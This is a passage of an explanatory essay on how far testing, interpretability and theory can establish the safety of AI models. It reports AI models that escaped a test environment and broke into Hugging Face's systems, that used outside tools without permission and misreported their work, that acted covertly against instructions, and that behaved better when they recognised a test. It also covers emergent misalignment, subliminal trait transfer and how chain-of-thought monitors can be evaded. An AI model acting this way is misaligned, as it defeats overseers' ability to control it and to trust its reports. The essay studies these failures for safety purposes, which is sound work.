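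Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency: knowing the algorithm a system follows as a whole, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run on a particular machine. Karpathy's 200 lines give a reader the second kind for a small transformer, and an experimenter can get the third by recording a run. The first kind is missing for large trained models, because the code specifies the arithmetic but not the method that training has put into the weights.

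Emily Sullivan thinks a model's opacity often matters less than how much evidence connects the model to the part of the world it is about. Doctors have independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so an opaque network that classifies photographs of moles can still help them understand the disease. Durán describes a network that supposedly identified criminals from their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. Nothing in it represented what makes someone a criminal, and no body of research supported a connection between faces and criminality. Sullivan's test is hard to apply to a chatbot, because evidence that connects its medical answers to the world doesn't support its legal answers.

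### Accuracy or explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, accuracy can matter more than explanation, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones "a lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and did the same with lithium for mood disorders. London also gives examples of theories that did harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than those who did not.

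Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that accuracy helps patients only if doctors use the system well, and that doctors tend to reject advice from systems they find opaque. Suppose doctors are right 80 per cent of the time on their own and are no more likely to reject bad advice than good. If an opaque system is right 95 per cent of the time and doctors follow it in 60 per cent of cases, they will be right in 89 per cent of cases overall. If a more understandable system is right 92 per cent of the time and doctors follow it in 90 per cent of cases, they will be right in about 91 per cent, so the less accurate system does more for patients.

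One compromise is to add explanations to an opaque system afterwards. Hatherley and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because such explanations only approximate what the system does. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximation can make doctors more accurate when they work with the system. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may also be smaller than both sides assume. Hatherley and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that simple models can match deep networks when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as medical data often do. For open-ended writing and conversation, however, no simple model comes close to a transformer.

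A system for predicting deaths from pneumonia is a difficult case for London's argument. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that their data linked asthma to a *lower* risk of death, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care. He is right, but the researchers noticed the problem because a more readable model, trained on the same data, had learned the link as an explicit rule.

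London and his critics disagree less about what to do. He would restrict each system to the tasks it has been tested on, and run trials that measure patients' health as well as the system's accuracy. Such trials would also show whether doctors ignore an opaque system.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without failing, and its chance of failing each one is p. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

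(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the result supports only the claim that it fails no more than about once in 1,000 uses. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 tests would all succeed less than 5 per cent of the time. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. In 1995, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting no deaths from new operations, and recommended it for samples of more than 30 cases.

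The true failure rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. But if people use the system a million times a day, 3,000 tests without a failure can't rule out 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

Some statisticians object to treating the bound as a cautious estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from what people already know and updating it with the new data. Starting with no information doesn't work well, because there are several ways to represent ignorance and they give different results. After 3,000 tests without a failure, one standard choice gives an average estimate of one failure in 3,000 uses and another gives one in 6,000. If experience with very similar systems counts as one failure in 10,000 uses, the estimate becomes one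 in 13,000. Understanding how a system works helps people decide which other systems are similar.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that bounds can also be too pessimistic when people combine them. Suppose a machine has ten parts, any of which can cause a failure, and each has passed 3,000 tests of its own. Adding the ten bounds gives one failure in 100 uses. But ten parts with failure rates near their bounds would be very unlikely to pass every test. Treating the results together brings the bound for the whole machine back to about one in 1,000.

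The rule of three assumes independent trials, only two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*. For the probability to stay constant, the tests must resemble later use. An inspector can test a boiler at more than its working pressure, and a drug trial can enrol the kind of patient who will take the drug. Tests of some AI systems come close to this. In 2018, for example, researchers tested IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, on 900 patients in ordinary clinics. But a general-purpose assistant receives requests that its testers never imagined. If it fails on a tenth of some unusual type of request, and that type makes up 1 per cent of its use but none of the tests, it will fail once in 1,000 uses even if it passed every test. Thalidomide's record had the same gap, because it didn't include pregnancy.

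Tests may not be independent when a program generates them. If 3,000 prompts describe 30 situations, each worded in 100 ways, and the wording makes no difference, they count as only 30 trials. The bound is then about one failure in 10 uses. Every copy of an AI model also has identical weights, so millions of people can run into the same flaw on the day of its release. Boilers of the same design can share a flaw too, but they differ in their plates, joints and rust, and engineers built them over many years.

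Testers also have to recognise a failure. A boiler explosion or an aeroplane crash is obvious, but a fluent answer can be wrong without anyone noticing. If testers catch only one failure in ten, 3,000 apparently clean tests can support only a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100. Medicine has the same problem. Doctors treated children with Reye's syndrome for years before anyone connected the illness with aspirin.

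Slow deployment gave engineers time to find problems that their tests had missed. In *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, Leveson (1994) wrote that there had been few computer-related accidents because people had been cautious about letting computers control dangerous equipment. She added that this use was growing rapidly as people came to accept its economic benefits.

Finally, the system must behave the same way whether or not someone is testing it. A boiler can't detect an inspection, but Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. An AI model can develop similar behaviour without anyone programming it in, and some models already show signs of recognising tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't help, because the bound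 applies only to its behaviour under test.

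## What does the gap mean for the safety of AI systems?

Without a theory of training, developers can't predict how further training will change a model's behaviour, and some changes have surprised even specialists.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already trained as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small dataset. Theirs contained 6,000 examples in which ordinary programming requests were answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But when asked about things unrelated to programming, it also began praising dictators and suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly.

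They named this "emergent misalignment". A model is misaligned if it acts against what its developers and users intend. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers found the real results highly surprising.

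Theories of generalisation are little help here because they concern new data of the same kind as the training data, not how training a model on code affects its answers about money.

In a control experiment, researchers added to the requests that the code was for a security course. This nearly identical training data produced much less broad misbehaviour, so the insecure code can't be the whole cause.

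One explanation is that the training data serve as evidence about their author. Suppose the model starts out predicting text as if its author were careful with 99 per cent probability and reckless with 1 per cent, and a reckless author is three times as likely as a careful one to supply flawed code without a warning. Five such examples multiply the odds of recklessness by 3⁵, from 1:99 to 243:99, which is a probability of 71 per cent. Reckless people also give bad advice about money and health, so the change extends beyond code. If the flawed code is requested for a security course, a careful author is just as likely to supply it, so the odds stay at 1:99.

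A rival explanation, without any such inference, is that gradient descent changes whichever parameters lower the loss on insecure code, and that some of those parameters also happen to affect other behaviour.

Nadaf tested the two accounts on a model with 14 billion parameters. He had the model process the same text after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the differences for four unrelated subjects already lay largely in the same few directions. Removing those directions from the model's activity during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the original model's activity made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

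This is good evidence that the model already contained something like a reckless persona, which fine-tuning then strengthened. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have worked partly by preventing the model from learning from the fine-tuning data at all. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original contrast in his own fine-tuned models' answers. Misaligned answers made up 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the total for models trained on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the educational version.

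Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with incorrect advice, with rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and even with data whose individual examples look innocent. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) review these experiments and conclude that the cause is still unsettled, because each explanation rests on different models and data. They also distrust the reported rates of misalignment, because most studies use a few dozen questions at most and the rate can shift when a different AI model judges the same answers.

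To measure the effect better, they fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception and dangerous advice. They left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways, which a developer who tracked only the overall rate would miss.

Researchers can predict some of a model's behaviour without knowing its cause. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question, recorded before fine-tuning, helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Developers could use such predictions to decide where to look for misalignment, but they would still need to know which questions to ask.

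### A preference hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported another surprise in July 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a misaligned teacher could also make a student misaligned, even after the researchers removed those with sinister associations, such as 666.

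Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose a tiny network has two parameters, a and b. Its score for owls is a + b, and its score for some number is 2a − b. Training the teacher to score owls higher raises both parameters by 0.1, which raises the owl score by 0.2 and, as a side effect, the number score by 0.1. The student starts from the original parameters and is trained only to match the teacher's number score. Gradient descent moves its parameters in the direction (2, −1), raising a by 0.04 and lowering b by 0.02. This raises its owl score by 0.02, even though its training didn't include owls.

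Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. If J lists how the outputs on the unrelated data change with each parameter, and Δ is the teacher's small change in parameters, the student's first step on squared error is ηJᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, to a first approximation. The proof requires both to start from the same parameters. In another network, the number score might depend on a and b differently, and copying it could just as easily make the student like owls less.

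The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect in a language model or identify what in the teacher links owls to numbers. The link could be meaningful, for example if a model that favours cats writes more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, or it could be an accident of the parameters. To test this, Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the parameters shared by teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links and create more accidental ones. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, which suggests that the links are accidental, though they accept that noise may not be the only cause of the increase.

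If the links are accidental, reading the training data won't reveal the trait. Hadley and Gultepe could sometimes detect it in the gradients the data produced, but only when they had biased the teacher by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular shortcut. LoRA fine-tuning leaves each original matrix W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

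W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where α sets the size of the change and r, the rank, is the number of columns in B. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The table shows how often a student named the wolf, depending on the rank and on whether the test used the same opening instructions as the training. Its rate before training was 8.9 per cent.

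| Rank | Same instructions | No instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 12.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect looks fragile because it peaked at an intermediate rank, mostly vanished when the instructions changed, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can say whether these findings explain the original results. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe found one close to 100 per cent.

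So the immediate danger may be small. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent when both models come from the same original, though broader training questions can produce it between models that don't. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that, across 30 traits, related ones tended to transfer together. More broadly, developers often train new models on text from older ones, and they can no longer assume that text will have harmless effects because they have filtered out everything that looks harmful.

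### Models that recognise tests

Testing every model thoroughly is less effective against such surprises if the model can distinguish a test from real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which from ordinary use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

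Recognising a test does no harm unless it changes a model's behaviour. Later that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop acting covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often included the possibility that it was in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they weakened it. They concluded that test recognition might account for part of the improvement.

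This need not involve a plan to deceive. Training contains many artificial problems that reward textbook behaviour, so a model may have learned to behave that way when a prompt looks artificial. Either way, its test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests and recognises 90 per cent of them. Only the other 300 give direct evidence about its behaviour in use, so by the 3/n rule the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

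One remedy is to monitor real use. In July 2026, OpenAI described misaligned actions that its pre-deployment tests had not captured, which occurred during long internal sessions. It built a monitor that can pause a session. When it replayed a small set of the problematic sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity.

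Many monitors rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, had called it a rare window into how models make decisions and warned that it could be lost. A model may omit the reasoning that matters. Training can make this worse, because penalising a model for writing down a plan to cheat may stop it from writing the plan but not from cheating.

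### How developers decide

Leading developers now follow written policies on severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies. Under them, developers generally set capability thresholds, test whether models reach them, and must have safeguards for any model that does. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it. An internal group of senior staff makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

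Capability thresholds let a developer postpone hard questions about how a model will behave by first testing what it is able to do. Anthropic has written that the cleanest argument that current models won't cause a catastrophe is probably that they lack the capability. This argument doesn't require a theory of training, but it fails once a model passes the threshold, and that moment can be hard to forecast because some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

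*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments. A simple one for an AI coding assistant might claim that the assistant can't leak customer data because it has no access to any, and cite an inspection of its permissions as evidence. It is much harder to support a claim that the assistant wouldn't leak data it could access.

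OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

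OpenAI's guidelines are mostly about procedure. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean up tasks that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records and track whether models recognise tests, with set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* adds that a colleague must write a dissenting report on each safety case and that each senior reviewer can veto the training run. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by ablation, much as they would with a new architecture.

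These precautions are sensible, but they don't supply the missing evidence. A dissenting colleague can find a gap in the argument but have no way to fill it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who study safety assurance at the University of York, want to rethink the foundations of AI safety cases.

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had found that the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI planned to train the same base model again and use it in later versions.

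That decision supports testing, since the tests found the problems before the public did. But the company apparently could not prevent the regression by design, and its remedy was to try again. By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before each new stage.

OpenAI has also proposed a common measure for deciding when developers should stop. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company called on 30 November for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, and the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI would track progress partly by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss.

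Perplexity is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is, because a small drop can accompany a large gain in ability. The corrected scaling law predicts perplexities of about 7.4 for Gopher and 7.2 for Chinchilla, though their test scores were well apart. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexities are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI publishes.

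### Was the Hugging Face incident a failure of theory?

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing some training and strengthening its controls.

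The escape itself looks like an ordinary security failure. A test environment that lets a capable attacker out is badly built whether the attacker is a person or a program, and engineers can fix it without knowing why transformers work. The company's later remedies support this view, since they include isolating the computers and cutting training off from the live internet. On 20 September another model in training got through a misconfigured network service. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, and that it can now cut off research models' output within 35 seconds.

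The lack of theory matters more in explaining why the models went beyond their assignment. Nobody could work out from their training how they would behave when they had the opportunity. Better theory might have warned OpenAI that it needed stronger containment, but so might a more pessimistic assumption, which OpenAI could easily have made without better theory.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company held back its largest planned training run while it studied behaviour in smaller models. This is sensible, though the larger model may still behave differently.

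### Does understanding have to come first?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in April 2025 that interpretability is in a race with the growing power of AI models. He wanted it to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, as a medical scan detects disease. In 2026, Horvitz and West took a similar view of the need for understanding. The best argument for this position is that tests cover only the situations testers think of, while knowledge of a model's mechanism can show what it would do in others. If an AI failure were irreversible, nobody could learn from it the way boiler engineers learned from explosions.

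The objection is that "understanding" is not a clear standard. Researchers may never find a complete theory, and people have made many opaque technologies acceptably safe. Amodei's version partly avoids this objection, because detecting most problems in a particular model requires much less than a theory of deep learning.

Supporters of testing and layered safeguards can point to other industries, where no single barrier has to be perfect. If three independent safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions, together they miss only one in 1,000. Supporters can also cite progress made without theory, such as Anthropic's report in August 2026 that automated researchers, AI systems that run their own experiments, had reduced ten alignment failures. If trial and error produced the transformer, it may also improve how transformers behave.

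The weak point of the simple calculation is its assumption that the three safeguards fail independently. If 2 per cent of dangerous actions look harmless to all three, together they miss at least 2 per cent, or 20 times as many as the calculation implies. A model that detects monitoring could cause such a shared failure. Experiments can reduce only the failures that someone has thought to measure, and a lower measured failure rate may mean that the failures have become harder to find. Domingues and colleagues cite models that passed the standard tests after treatment for emergent misalignment but still misbehaved when certain cues appeared.

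Interpretability could in principle expose such hidden behaviour, but it can't yet give the assurance that Amodei wants. Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that it won't reliably detect deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several. If researchers found no mechanism for deception in a model, they would still need an almost complete account of the model to show that it has none, and even the optimists about readable neurons can't interpret thousands of them in a large model. Another difficulty is that a misaligned model still tended to misbehave after Nadaf edited the persona directions out of its parameters.

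An internal signal can be useful even if it misses some deceptive answers. If it caught half of them and failed in different cases from the tests, it would halve the number that go undetected. It would help most in checking whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more demanding standard, under which developers would pair an AI system with a model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes and a verifier that produces a guarantee. For example, an AI system might design a controller for a chemical reactor and write a proof that the pressure stays below 10 bar. A small, trusted program can check the proof, so nobody needs to understand the system that wrote it.

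This approach is attractive because it doesn't require a theory of neural networks. But the guarantee holds only if the model of the reactor is accurate, and a similar guarantee for a general-purpose assistant would require a model of the people it talks to and a precise definition of harm. For now, the approach suits controllers and software much better than conversation.

Some researchers worry that a better theory would make AI more dangerous by speeding up its development. μP, for instance, makes large training runs cheaper but doesn't directly make the resulting models honest. A theory that predicted which data make a model deceptive would help more with safety, but a developer could also use it to train more capable models with fewer failed runs.

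This is a reason to choose research topics carefully, but a weak reason to avoid theory. Capabilities have advanced quickly without theory, so withholding it would slow developers less than it would hinder the people who have to judge whether their models are safe.

### What each claim requires

Much of this disagreement comes from treating safety as a single claim. The table separates some of the claims that a developer might make.

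| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model can't reach the internet during training | Ordinary security engineering, tested by attack |
| This reactor controller keeps the pressure below 10 bar | A checked proof and an accurate model of the reactor |
| The model rarely gives dangerous advice on requests like these | Tests of that model on a fair sample, without signs that it recognises them |
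| The model worked out this answer in these steps | Experiments on that model's internal activity |
| Fine-tuning on this dataset, before anyone tries it, won't harm other behaviour | A theory of how training on one subject affects others |
| A much larger model trained in the same way will also be honest | A theory of how behaviour changes with scale and training |
| The model will never deceive anyone, whatever the situation | A theory or proof covering situations that nobody has tested |

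The first two claims are the safest to rely on because they hold even if the model is entirely opaque. The next two need evidence about the particular model, and the developer has to collect it again after each significant change, since training on even a small dataset can alter behaviour on unrelated subjects.

For the last three, a theory needn't explain everything about deep learning. A well-tested law that predicted dishonesty from the training data would support the claim about a larger model, even if nobody could derive the law, just as a scaling law supports a forecast of the loss. Developers don't have such a law. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor, even though the same company had just tested and released that predecessor.
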